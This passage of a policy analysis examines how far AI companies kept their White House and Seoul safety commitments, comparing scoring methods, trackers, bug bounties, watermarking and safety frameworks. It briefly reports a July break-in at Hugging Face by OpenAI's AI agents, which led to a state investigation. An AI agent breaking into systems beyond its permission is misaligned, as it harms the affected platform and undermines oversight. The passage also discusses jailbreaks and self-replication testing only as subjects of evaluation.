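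The information-sharing criteria require companies to share information that isn't public, but the evidence rule requires public proof that they did. Wang and colleagues therefore give companies credit for belonging to an organisation that exists partly for this kind of sharing, such as the Frontier Model Forum. Membership is reasonable evidence of sharing, but it doesn't show that a particular company shared anything.

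The bottom of each range is also somewhat uncertain, because it assumes that the companies described themselves accurately. One of Anthropic's points for weight security rests on a 2023 statement that it was implementing certain controls. Stability AI got a point for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks because it had made commitments about sharing information on child abuse material, so the team accepted one promise as evidence that the company had kept another. But Meta got no points for saying it intended to introduce insider threat detection.

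An auditor could narrow a range without checking every unknown. Suppose one with inside access picked ten of the 37 weight security zeros at random and found that the company had kept its promise in four. Applying that 40% to all 37 would add about 15 points to the eight already shown, for a rate of roughly 51%. A sample of ten would leave a wide margin of error, but the estimate would still be far better than a range of 18% to 100%. Similarly, the range for corporate climate targets runs from 61% to 92% if every disappeared target is unknown, and the partial check of the silent firms reduced it to a rough estimate of 72%.

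### The case for judging companies by what they publish

Wang and colleagues scored unknowns as zeros. They considered it appropriate to judge the companies on their disclosures, because the companies had made these commitments with a great deal of publicity and had spoken in favour of transparency. The rule is also fair in one sense, since every company controls its own score by deciding what to publish. If the team had relied on leaks and press coverage, it would probably have learned more about the best-known companies than about the rest.

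The team also accepts that secrecy can be legitimate. A detailed account of how a company protects its weights could help someone steal them. A company may also lack the authority to reveal what it has shared with a government or a competitor.

They answer that companies could nearly always disclose a little more without harming themselves. At least one company earned each of the three points for weight security, so some disclosure about all three is evidently possible. The argument is partly persuasive, because a company that says it has an insider threat programme, as Anthropic did, gives a thief very little help. But although it shows that the other companies could have said more, it doesn't show that they had no security measures to disclose.

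The rule is therefore a good measure of how far companies let the public check their promises, but a poor test of whether those promises were broken. It also favours companies that publish a lot, which may explain part of the gap between the Frontier Model Forum's members and the other signatories.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* faces the same difficulty, but it starts from written policies, which it scores at face value. As a result, it may underrate a company that does more than it discloses and overrate one that does less than it promises. Outsiders can't distinguish these cases without independent audits.

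### Would other people have given the same scores?

Two people can read the same documents and still disagree about whether the evidence is sufficient. Wang and colleagues call their two scorers' initial agreement of 75.6% (363 of 480 pairs) "substantial", but this figure includes pairs on which the scorers would have agreed by chance.

Cohen's kappa is a common way to correct for this. It compares the agreement beyond chance with the most that was possible:

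kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. To calculate it, we need to know how often each scorer awarded a point in the first round. Wang and colleagues report only the final scores, so assume that both scorers awarded points at the final rate of 53.3%. By chance, both would say yes in 0.533 × 0.533 = 28% of cases and both would say no in 0.467 × 0.467 = 22%, which makes 50% in total. Kappa is then:

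(0.756 − 0.502) ÷ (1 − 0.502) = 0.51

In terms of pairs, chance alone would produce about 241 agreements. The scorers had 122 more than that, out of a possible 239 more.

By a common rule of thumb, a kappa of 0.51 is "moderate" agreement, and "substantial" agreement begins just above 0.6. The estimate depends, though not very strongly, on how often the scorers are assumed to have awarded points. If both had awarded them 65% of the time, kappa would be 0.46. Kappa would also be slightly lower without the 36 default points, which needed little judgement about evidence. If the scorers agreed on all 36, they agreed on 327 of the other 444 pairs (74%), and kappa for those pairs is about 0.47.

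The final scores may be more consistent than this suggests, because the team refined its criteria as disagreements came up and discussed the 117 disputed pairs. But another team might still reach different answers, and nobody appears to have tested the finished criteria on new scorers. The disputed pairs are 24% of the total, so resolving all of them in the companies' favour would make the overall average 24 percentage points higher than resolving all of them against the companies. No real team would be that one-sided, but a difference of several points between teams wouldn't be surprising.

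The whole exercise also has only one figure for agreement between scorers. They probably agreed more often on whether a company reports its model's capabilities than on whether it "advances privacy", but without a separate figure for each type of commitment, nobody can tell which types have the least reliable scores.

Some inconsistencies remained after the discussions. Palantir got its default points for weight security because the team didn't consider it a frontier model developer. Scale AI, which the team also judged on a product instead of a model, got three zeros. Removing Scale AI from the denominator as well would raise the lowest rate for this type only from 18% to 19%, but Scale AI would then count as exempt from the commitment instead of failing it.

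### When companies grade themselves

Eight of the 16 signatories (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce) had published material or otherwise discussed how they were meeting the commitments. These accounts are useful for finding evidence but much weaker for judging whether a commitment was kept, because they often contain general claims without proof, and Wang and colleagues disagreed with several of them.

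Meta claimed to have fulfilled the information sharing commitment by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues counted that material towards public reporting instead, because they required companies to share something beyond what they had already made public. The White House text doesn't include this requirement. Companies committed to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments", and publishing something does share it with both. But the scorers' reading makes more sense, because if publication were enough, the information sharing commitment would add little to the public reporting one. Publication would also be an odd way to share methods for getting round safeguards. Meta still earned three of the four points for this type through its memberships.

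The disagreement with Salesforce is about what its bug bounty covers. The company credited itself with encouraging outsiders to report weaknesses, citing a bounty meant to prevent AI-powered cyber threats, but didn't specify whether it covers weaknesses in Salesforce's own AI systems. Wang and colleagues gave the company a zero, but "unknown" would be more accurate. Salesforce could settle the question by stating on its website whether the bounty covers those systems.

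A company assessing itself can also leave out evidence against it, and the scoring doesn't fully correct for this. Wang and colleagues ignored contradictory conduct, such as the encryption on Meta's platforms, so that all companies would face the same baseline. Meta therefore earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child protection groups. Under this scoring, a company loses a point if evidence is missing but not if there is evidence against it. Some commitments that scored zero were probably kept, and some that earned a point may have been broken.

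Under the three verdicts, the scorer would first need to decide what Meta promised. If it promised only to take some steps to protect children, it has shown that it did. If it promised that its conduct as a whole would protect them, the partnerships don't show whether it kept the promise, and "unknown" seems the fairest verdict.

### Audits, laws and evaluators inside the companies

Someone with access to a company's internal records could determine whether many of the commitments with unknown outcomes were kept or broken. Nobody had that job when Wang and colleagues scored the White House commitments. This has begun to change, mainly for safety frameworks.

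California's Senate Bill 53 has the most direct effect so far. According to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the bill's heaviest duties fall on developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. If one of these companies has not published a safety framework, that is now evidence of a breach. The law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, though what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. Courts will find it as hard as scorers do to judge whether a developer kept a promise to take "appropriate" measures.

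The law covers catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. It could produce evidence about dangerous capabilities and perhaps security, but probably not much about watermarking or public education.

New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws and California's as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois will add audits from 2028. An audit would be especially useful for model weight security, because an auditor can confirm that controls exist without publishing how they work. How much the public learns will depend on whether the auditor checks conduct or only paperwork, and on how much of the result is published.

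California may go further. On 18 November 2026 it published recommendations for new legislation, including ongoing oversight requirements for developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). These are proposals, so they don't yet produce any evidence.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company and can see things it doesn't publish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting them in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators could check promises that no outsider can check now, if they are free to report what they find. For now, the two pledges are themselves voluntary commitments and add to the total number to be counted.

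As of mid-November 2026, none of these checks appears to have led to an official finding that a developer broke its own framework. The closest case is in California and follows a July break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state's justice department announced a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Investigators can use a subpoena to obtain the kind of internal documents that Wang and colleagues never had.

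California sued OpenAI on 15 November. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect people. No court has yet ruled on the allegation. Even a ruling against OpenAI might not resolve whether it broke its Preparedness Framework, because a court could find that the company misled the public without deciding whether it violated any particular clause. A settlement could also leave the question open.

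A scorer shouldn't record a broken commitment just because of the lawsuit, but needn't wait for a ruling if documents from the case clearly show what OpenAI did. Anyone who repeats the White House scoring would have to change its evidence rule to use those documents, because the current rule would exclude even a court's finding against OpenAI.

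## Do other reviews of the White House commitments agree?

A journalist, a newsletter and a policy institute have also examined what companies did after signing. None calculated an adherence rate for the White House commitments, so their findings can be compared with those of Wang and colleagues only by type of commitment.

Melissa Heikkilä wrote the broadest of these reviews for MIT Technology Review in July 2024, a year after the first seven companies signed. She asked all seven how they had addressed each commitment, and all but Inflection replied. Outside researchers also commented. According to Wang and colleagues, she found that companies had taken technical steps such as red-teaming and watermarking and had invested in safety research, but she found less evidence of progress on information sharing, third-party reporting and public reporting. The Benton Institute's summary of her article,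 *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024), adds that it wasn't clear whether the companies would have taken these steps anyway.

Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, also written for the first anniversary, relies mostly on interviews. Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch told the newsletter that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. The scores fit both that remark and the newsletter's more negative headline. Pairing each of the first seven signatories with each of the eight commitments gives 56 cases. The company met at least one indicator in 51 of them (91%) but every indicator in only 16 (29%).

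The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, also asked companies about the White House commitments, but its report rates only a separate accord on elections.

### The same companies, type by type

Heikkilä looked at seven companies and Wang and colleagues looked at 16, so the table includes the average for those seven alone. The table gives Heikkilä's findings as Wang and colleagues summarise them.

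| Commitment type | Score, all 16 | Score, first seven | Heikkilä | Transformer | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 92% | 100% | Steps taken | – | Agreement |
| Societal risk research | 55% | 71% | Investment in safety research | – | Agreement |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 57% | Steps taken | No self-replication tests at Microsoft or Meta | Agreement on the gaps, conflict on the overall picture |
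| Third-party reporting | 34% | 71% | Less evidence of progress | Bounties exclude important problems | Conflict |
| Information sharing | 53% | 75% | Less evidence of progress | – | Conflict |
| Public reporting | 64% | 76% | Less evidence of progress | Companies don't share red-teaming results | Conflict |
| Model weight security | 23% | 38% | – | – | Silence |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | 43% | – | – | Silence |

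Wang and colleagues write that their findings largely agree with Heikkilä's. That looks right for third-party reporting if we use the average for all 16 companies, which is only 34%, but the seven companies she asked average 71%. Those seven also score higher on information sharing and public reporting than on red-teaming, although Heikkilä found more evidence of progress on red-teaming than on any of the other three areas.

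The most likely explanation is that companies can easily earn many of the points for these three types, for example by joining a forum or describing what a model can do. A journalist looking for progress would probably give little weight to either.

### Why did red-teaming look better to the journalists?

Timing can't explain why the academic score for red-teaming is so low. Wang and colleagues accepted evidence up to December 2024, five months after Heikkilä's article, so companies had longer to earn points. The remaining explanations are the choice of companies and the standard they had to meet.

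Heikkilä didn't use a numerical standard. If we apply a lenient test and pass any company that described some red-teaming, including taking part in a public event, every signatory except Palantir would pass.

| Standard | All 16 companies | First seven |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the three indicators | 35% | 57% |
| Any red-teaming described | 94% | 100% |

The figure rises by 65 percentage points from the top left of this table to the bottom right. If we change the companies first, they account for 22 of those points and the standard for 43. If we change the standard first, it accounts for 58 and the companies for only about six. So the standard explains between about two-thirds and nine-tenths of the difference. Leaving out Inflection, which didn't reply to Heikkilä, would raise the academic average further, to 67%.

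Some of the points that the seven companies missed are debatable. The team gave Amazon nothing for external red-teaming because it found "no relevant evidence". Yet in explaining one of Amazon's public reporting scores, it notes that Amazon reports using external red-teaming but doesn't give the results. In its reply to the Brennan Center, Schrantz (2025), Amazon also mentions working with other companies on red-teaming methods for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. If Amazon had received the point for external red-teaming, the average for the seven would be 62%.

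The missing points for self-replication seem much better supported, because Transformer also found that Microsoft and Meta didn't appear to test for it. A Meta spokesperson confirmed to the newsletter that the company hadn't specifically tested for it. Meta's failure to run this test was therefore known by mid-2024, which a search of its documents couldn't have established. The spokesperson added that Meta did test for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor to self-replication. But the White House text lists self-replication separately from cyber capabilities, so this is partial compliance at best.

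Neither standard measures how well a company did its red-teaming. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in a week and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. The report doesn't affect OpenAI's full marks for red-teaming, which are for a later model, o1. Grant Fergusson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a digital rights group, told Transformer that outsiders don't know exactly what companies test for in their red-teaming or what the results are.

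The companies outside the first seven may also have promised less. The White House text of September 2023 says that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in developing AI. So a low score is weaker evidence of a broken promise for a company that mainly builds products on other companies' models than for Microsoft or Meta.

### Does a bug bounty count if it excludes jailbreaks?

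The clearest factual conflict is over OpenAI's bug bounty. Transformer reports that the bounty excluded problems with the company's models, even though the commitment covers them. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points for third-party reporting, one of them because it had expanded the bounty "to include model issues". They cite an OpenAI document from 2023, so a policy change after Transformer's article probably doesn't explain the conflict. The two reviews may have counted different problems as model issues.

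To settle this, a scorer would need the bounty's rules as they stood in 2024. If Transformer is right and OpenAI loses one point, its overall score falls from 83% to 80%, the same as Anthropic's. If it loses both points, its score falls to 77%, the same as Google's.

Transformer accepts that Google, Microsoft and Meta technically kept the commitment, but their bounties didn't reward people for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, or for showing that a model would help with misuse. Stein-Perlman thinks the commitment is so vague that even a bounty excluding many model problems arguably complies with it.

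But the White House text gives "unsafe behaviors" as an example of the weaknesses that companies should reward people for reporting, and a successful jailbreak seems to qualify. If a bounty had to cover jailbreaks to count, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI would lose six points between them. Anthropic would keep its two, because it had expanded its programme specifically to find jailbreaks. If the bounties at Adobe, Amazon and Inflection also cover jailbreaks, the average would fall from 34% to 16% for all 16 companies and from 71% to 29% for the first seven, which is much closer to what Heikkilä found.

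### The Brennan Center's request for evidence

In December 2024 the Brennan Center wrote to companies that had signed the AI Elections Accord, eight promises made at the Munich Security Conference that February about deceptive AI content. It asked Amazon and Google, which had also signed the White House commitments, for statements on both the accord and those commitments, and told Amazon that it would analyse companies' progress on them.

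The Brennan Center's later report, *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), covers only the accord. It draws on companies' replies to a letter from Senator Mark Warner, updates on the accord's website, and replies to the Brennan Center's own request. Of the 27 signatories, 85% gave the senator some information, but only 12 (44%) answered the Brennan Center. Across the three sources, companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the eight commitments. A company can address a commitment without keeping it, so this figure doesn't measure adherence.

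The Brennan Center rated each commitment as met, partly met or not met, and accepted the companies' written statements as true. It marked commitments that didn't apply to a company as not applicable instead of giving credit. The ratings depend heavily on whether companies reported. Companies that submitted no report account for 65.5% of the "not met" ratings, according to the methods appendix, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025).

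The Brennan Center gave Google two different ratings for the same promise to educate the public because Google wrote more about it in one document than in the other. In its website update, Google wrote in general terms that it supported media literacy, and the Brennan Center rated the commitment partly met. In its letter to Warner, Google described information panels on elections and a €25 million investment in media literacy, which earned a rating of met. The Brennan Center used the better rating in its overall results, which is sensible if the aim is to judge what a company did.

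The Brennan Center didn't rate the replies about the White House commitments, but they are still useful evidence. Google went through the commitments one by one. For information sharing, it listed its signing of the Seoul commitments, which is a new promise and not evidence that it kept the old one. For model weight security, it wrote that it develops, trains and stores its models within its own infrastructure, where it "can apply" its security framework. It didn't mention an insider threat programme, although the commitment names one. A scorer who asked companies directly would therefore still need follow-up questions about each part of the promise, like the one Transformer put to Meta.

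### What do image generators actually do?

Outsiders can test watermarking without asking the companies. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 widely used AI image generators. They judged watermarking adequate in 19 (38%) and deepfake labelling adequate in four (8%). Wang and colleagues' average score for watermarking is 92%, or 84% without default points.

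The 8% figure is the less relevant one because it concerns visible labels, which EU law requires on deepfakes, while the White House text also accepts invisible watermarks and provenance data. The researchers assessed how ready the industry was for the EU rules, not whether companies had kept a promise to the US government.

Even the 38% doesn't contradict the academic score, because the two figures cover different products. Only eight White House signatories generate images or audio, and all eight could be among the 19 systems that passed. Many image apps run on another company's model. Such an app fails the test if it leaves out the watermark, even if the model's developer marks every image from its own products. The White House promise covers only a company's own publicly available systems introduced after it has developed a watermark.

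Measurements of a product can also disagree with the company's documents about it. Companies often mark an image by attaching a signed record of its origin, using a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Six of the eight signatories that generate images or audio sit on the coalition's steering committee. But screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove the record, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). An unmarked image on social media could therefore come from a company that marks everything it produces.

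Invisible watermarks last longer, but outsiders may be unable to detect them. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that Meta claims to use one but does not share the model that detects it. A test of Meta's images could therefore miss a watermark that is there.

Company documents can make a practice look more complete than it is. Under the White House scoring, a company gets credit for having a way to mark content, regardless of what share of its content is marked. Microsoft got its audio point for watermarking the output of one voice feature. Meta got its point for detection tools because it mentioned building them. If Meta had lost that point, the average without default points would be 81% instead of 84%.

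More recent accounts suggest that marking has since become more common, at least for images. *AI Watermarking* (2026) calls the practice "limited but growing". It says OpenAI has only declared an intention to add C2PA data to its images, which seems out of date. According to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), OpenAI now combines C2PA data with SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, and offers a service for checking supported content. *SynthID-Image* (2025), written by the system's developers, claims that SynthID marks all of Google's AI-generated imagery.

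Google's claim is precise enough to test. Someone could generate a few hundred images with each signatory's products and record how many carry a detectable mark before and after being uploaded to social media. Rijsbosch and colleagues have published their detection software, which would help with the marks that outsiders can read. Companies would have to provide access to detectors for the other marks.

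### Is public reporting as good as it looks?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the closest thing to an outside check on public reporting. Foundation models are general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, that companies build products on. The index scores developers on 100 indicators, covering the data and computing power behind a model, the model's properties and its use. It isn't fully independent of the White House scoring, because Wang and colleagues based their method on the index and one of them, Rishi Bommasani, led its early editions.

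The index's average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The lower score doesn't contradict the 64% for public reporting under the White House commitments, because the index also measures disclosure of training data and computing power, which the companies didn't promise in those commitments. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added indicators and scored companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

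The order of the companies is more informative. IBM ranked first in the index with 95 and also earned six of the seven points for White House public reporting. The Frontier Model Forum members that the index covered ranked in the middle, although Forum members had led on White House reporting. Part of that lead came from publishing tests for severe dangers, which a company can do while revealing very little about how it built the model.

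A closer check would use only the index's indicators that match the seven White House ones, and only companies that signed. Until someone does that, the fall in the index is a reason to be cautious about assuming the 64% from 2024 still holds.

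## What do trackers of the Seoul commitments and safety frameworks count?

Five organisations track the Seoul commitments or companies' safety frameworks. Only METR's record converts directly into an adherence rate, and it covers only the promise to publish a safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists which Seoul signatories have published one and which haven't. METR warns that listing a framework doesn't mean endorsing its contents.

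The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, also looked at the frameworks' contents. On 10 February 2025, the day the frameworks were due, it launched the Seoul Commitment Tracker, which covers what it calls the "five key components" of the pledge. The Midas Project (2025) reported that ten of the 16 original signatories had fallen short on at least one component, which implies that six (38%) had fulfilled them all. But the highest grade was a B-, which went to Anthropic, and six companies got an F.

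A company could fulfil every component and still get a mediocre grade, because the tracker also judges how good the policy is. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, told readers, "Don't take the grades too seriously". He called them one opinionated view of the commitments as written and, where there was evidence, as implemented.

AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's website, has a page of companies' commitments and a separate scorecard of their safety practices. The page could help someone count how many commitments companies have made, and Stein-Perlman asked readers to tell him about any he had missed. But he doesn't connect the page to the scorecard, so a company's score doesn't measure how many of the listed commitments it kept.

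In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI scores only the text of 12 companies' frameworks, using 65 criteria. The median company scored 18%. A company that adopted the best existing clause on every criterion would score 54%. SaferAI took its criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and calls them aspirational. Many cover things the companies never promised at Seoul, such as an internal audit of AI risks, so a low score isn't evidence of a broken commitment. SaferAI also discloses that it helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%.

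The Future of Life Institute has the broadest scope. Its July 2026 index grades nine companies on 37 indicators, only one of which is the Seoul commitments. The seven reviewers weighted the evidence as they saw fit and gave one grade for each of six subject areas. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't work out how much the Seoul indicator affected the result. Two of the nine companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek, never signed the Seoul commitments, but Alibaba scored higher than xAI and Mistral, which did sign.

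| Tracker | Unit | Scale | Companies | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's list | A company's framework | Published or not | All 20 signatories | Whether companies kept one promise |
| The Midas Project's tracker | A company's response to the pledge | Letter grades | 16 original signatories | Promise-keeping and document quality together |
| AI Lab Watch's commitments page | A commitment | None | AI companies in general | What companies promised |
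| SaferAI's scores | One criterion at one company | 0–100% | 12 with a framework | Document quality |
| Future of Life Institute's index | A company's record in one subject area | A+ to F | 9, including 7 signatories | Safety practices and policies in general |

### How many signatories published a framework?

The Seoul text allows one simple rate:

publication rate = signatories with a published framework ÷ all signatories

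By mid-March 2025, about a month after the deadline, METR listed 11 frameworks, including a draft from xAI. Seven signatories had published nothing. METR put IBM and Samsung in neither group, because IBM had only summarised how it already governed AI and Samsung had published a framework for AI on devices. By December 2025, Nvidia had published a framework, which brought METR's count to 12, and xAI had finished its draft.

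The next table gives the rate for the 16 original signatories and for all 20.

| Date and rule | Original 16 | All 20 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, without xAI's draft | 9 (56%) | 10 (50%) |
| March 2025, with xAI's draft | 10 (63%) | 11 (55%) |
| March 2025, with xAI's draft, IBM and Samsung | 12 (75%) | 13 (65%) |
| December 2025 | 10 (63%) | 12 (60%) |
| December 2025, with IBM and Samsung | 12 (75%) | 14 (70%) |

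The rate at the deadline could thus be between 50% and 75%. The most defensible figure seems to be 9 of 16, or 56%. The four later signatories joined only three days before the deadline, so counting them as late would be harsh. IBM and Samsung belong in the 16 but not the 9, because signatories promised a framework focused on severe risks. The March list might include a framework published a few weeks late, which would make the true figure slightly lower.

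By December, 12 of the 20 signatories (60%) had published a safety framework. This count includes the later signatories because they had had ten months to publish one. SaferAI names the same 12 companies and six that didn't publish, but leaves out IBM and Samsung. Dividing 12 by the 18 companies SaferAI names would give 67%.

xAI's draft, released in February 2025, is the hardest case. It covered only future models, and xAI set itself a deadline of 10 May for the final version. Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, citing the Midas Project, that xAI missed that deadline too. The final *Risk Management Framework* (2025) is dated 20 August, more than six months after the Seoul deadline.

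It seems reasonable to count a policy that a company is applying, whatever the company calls it, and to leave out one that doesn't yet apply to any released model. OpenAI's framework was still called a "Beta" in March 2025, but OpenAI had already used it to evaluate o1, a released model. Leaving it out as well would lower the rate for the original signatories to 8 of 16, or 50%.

Publication rates also differ between groups of companies. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum had published a framework by March 2025. Four of the other 14 signatories had done so by then, and six had by December. There was a similar gap in the White House scores. None of the three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) had published a framework.

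There is little sign of progress since then. Using evidence up to 3 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that Zhipu (now Z.ai) still hadn't published a framework, and it urged Mistral to publish a full one. It didn't grade the other four companies that SaferAI lists as having no framework (01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute).

Some of these companies may have frameworks that outsiders can't see. According to SaferAI, companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must give one to the EU's AI Office. But the Seoul commitment was to publish a framework, so a confidential one wouldn't fulfil it.

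The index also treats a missing framework differently than a publication rate does. METR's count gave neither Z.ai nor Mistral credit, but the index gave Z.ai a D- for safety frameworks and Mistral an F. The institute attributes Z.ai's grade largely to Chinese regulation, not the company's own leadership on safety. That may be a sensible way to assess risk, but it gives Z.ai some credit for rules it didn't write.

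### What is known about the other Seoul promises?

For most of the other promises, trackers have data on what companies wrote but not on what they did.

| Seoul promise | Main source of data | Signatories covered | What the data describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | METR | 20 | Conduct |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | SaferAI | 12 | Documents |
| Not proceed if the risk stays too high | SaferAI and METR | 12 | Documents |
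| Report to the public | SaferAI | 12 | Documents |
| Report to the public | Future of Life Institute | 7 | Partly conduct |
| Follow the framework in practice | None | – | Individual cases only |

On thresholds, the closest SaferAI criterion is whether a framework describes, at least in words, the most risk the company will accept. Eight of the 12 companies scored 25% or more, and three (Meta, OpenAI and xAI) scored 50% or more. The share of frameworks that pass is therefore 67% with a pass mark of 25%, and 25% with a pass mark of 50%. Out of all 20 signatories, the shares are 40% and 15%.

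The scores reflect differences in wording. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but xAI has no equivalent threshold for losing control of an AI system. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining "heightened risk" or "severe harm". No company states what probability of severe harm it would accept. The Midas Project had also found the thresholds vague in February 2025, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft.

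SaferAI's sample also makes the industry look better because it leaves out every signatory that broke the promise to publish. If the eight signatories without a framework each scored zero, the median across all 20 would be about 11% instead of 18%. Zero seems a fair score for the industry's written commitments, though it wouldn't measure what those eight companies do internally.

Reviewers disagree more about the promise not to proceed. SaferAI scored Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI highest on this, at 50% each, and gave the other eight companies 25% or less. But METR found no conditions for halting development in xAI's framework.

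The trackers disagree about xAI mostly over what counts as a promise to stop. SaferAI gave xAI credit for a clause saying it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system", but called the commitment heavily hedged. METR's reading is also reasonable, because xAI could shut down one system and still develop the next. The Future of Life Institute is more critical, finding that xAI has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a deployment decision, which makes the thresholds effectively non-binding.

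The other top scores also have caveats. OpenAI commits to halting development at its highest threshold but doesn't say whether it would withdraw a model already in use. Meta's commitment applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. SaferAI scored the version of Anthropic's policy from before the company weakened its pause pledge in February 2026, so that score is out of date.

Johnston questioned whether policies with escape clauses fulfil the Seoul commitments at all. His examples were Meta's promise of security measures as far as they are "commercially practicable" and Google DeepMind's warning that its adoption of some protocols may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones. He would prefer companies to label conditional plans as conditional. A scorer could follow his suggestion by giving full credit for publishing the document and then judging each clause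 separately.

None of the trackers records whether any company has reached the point at which it promised to stop, so nobody can include that promise when calculating the share of commitments kept, however well a framework words it.

We can compare what five companies promised to report publicly with a rough measure of what they share. The SaferAI column shows scores for the promise to disclose risk assessments, and the last column shows the Future of Life Institute's grades for information sharing.

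| Company | Promised disclosure, SaferAI | Information sharing, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | B+ |
| OpenAI | 75% | B- |
| xAI | 75% | D |
| Meta | 50% | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | B- |

Google DeepMind promised the least of the five companies and got the same grade as OpenAI, while xAI promised as much as any of them and got the lowest grade. The comparison is rough because the institute's grade also covers matters such as lobbying and relies on more recent evidence than SaferAI's scores. Still, using the SaferAI scores to predict which of these companies tells the public most would give badly wrong results for xAI and Google DeepMind.

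No tracker systematically measures whether companies follow their frameworks. The closest measure is the index's risk assessment section, which covers the tests companies carried out, not the ones they promised. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+ in that section, and xAI got a D-. But a company could test thoroughly and still skip a test its framework requires, or fully follow a weak framework while testing very little.

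Individual cases can provide some of the missing information. In December 2024 OpenAI released o1 with a report on its safety tests. It later added a statement that outside red-teaming and the tests under its framework had used a near-final version, not the released one. OpenAI considered the results applicable because the changes made after testing were small. Johnston saw this as a sign that OpenAI was already struggling to follow its framework.

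A scorer would need to check whether the framework allowed tests on an earlier version, and whether the changes were as small as OpenAI claimed. Even then, the scorer would know only whether OpenAI kept one clause for one release. To calculate an adherence rate, someone would have to list every clause that came due over a period, across all of a company's models, including the clauses that nobody complained about. Cases usually become public because something went wrong, so a collection of them, like any other list of breaches, can't show how often commitments are kept.

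### What does Grok 4 show about document scores?

xAI's 75% for promised disclosure was the joint highest score on that criterion. Yet xAI published the model card for Grok 4 about six weeks late. SaferAI cites this case to explain why its scores may "overrate Providers with detailed commitments and poor follow-through".

A framework can earn a high score for promises that no event has yet tested. SaferAI gave the 75% for the promise, and publishing the model card on time wouldn't have raised it.

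SaferAI gave the 75% to xAI's final framework, which replaced the draft only on the day the late model card came out. xAI therefore didn't break the framework that SaferAI scored, although it may have broken the draft.

A scorer has to treat xAI's draft consistently. If it counts as a published framework in February, xAI met the Seoul deadline but is accountable for the missing model card in July. If it doesn't count, xAI missed the deadline but had no framework to break when it released Grok 4. Crediting xAI for the draft in February and ignoring it in July would favor the company both times. The draft also covered only future models. Grok 4 came out five months later, so it seems natural to count it as one, but xAI could argue that work on the model had begun before the draft was published.

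Weakening a commitment can lower a company's document score while raising its adherence rate, because a weaker commitment is easier to keep. SaferAI gives less credit for "may" than for "will". In its draft framework, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in some situations, but the final version says "we may notify". xAI also dropped a commitment to have outside experts test its safeguards. SaferAI lowered several of xAI's scores as a result.

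The same change can raise a company's adherence rate, because a company can hardly break a promise that it "may" do something. Suppose a framework contains ten firm promises and the company keeps eight, a rate of 80%. If the company rewrites the other two with "may" before they fall due, a scorer who counts only firm promises in the current text will find that it kept eight out of eight. Its adherence rate rises to 100% and its document score falls, although its conduct is the same.

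Companies under less scrutiny may promise more than they carry out. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to a company outside the five that SaferAI considers the leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). SaferAI suggests that the leaders could learn from the others, but also that companies with less capable models may face less pressure to carry out what they write, which makes it easier to write an ambitious document. Choosing between these explanations would require comparing the strength of each company's commitments with its documented conduct, which SaferAI recommends as further work.
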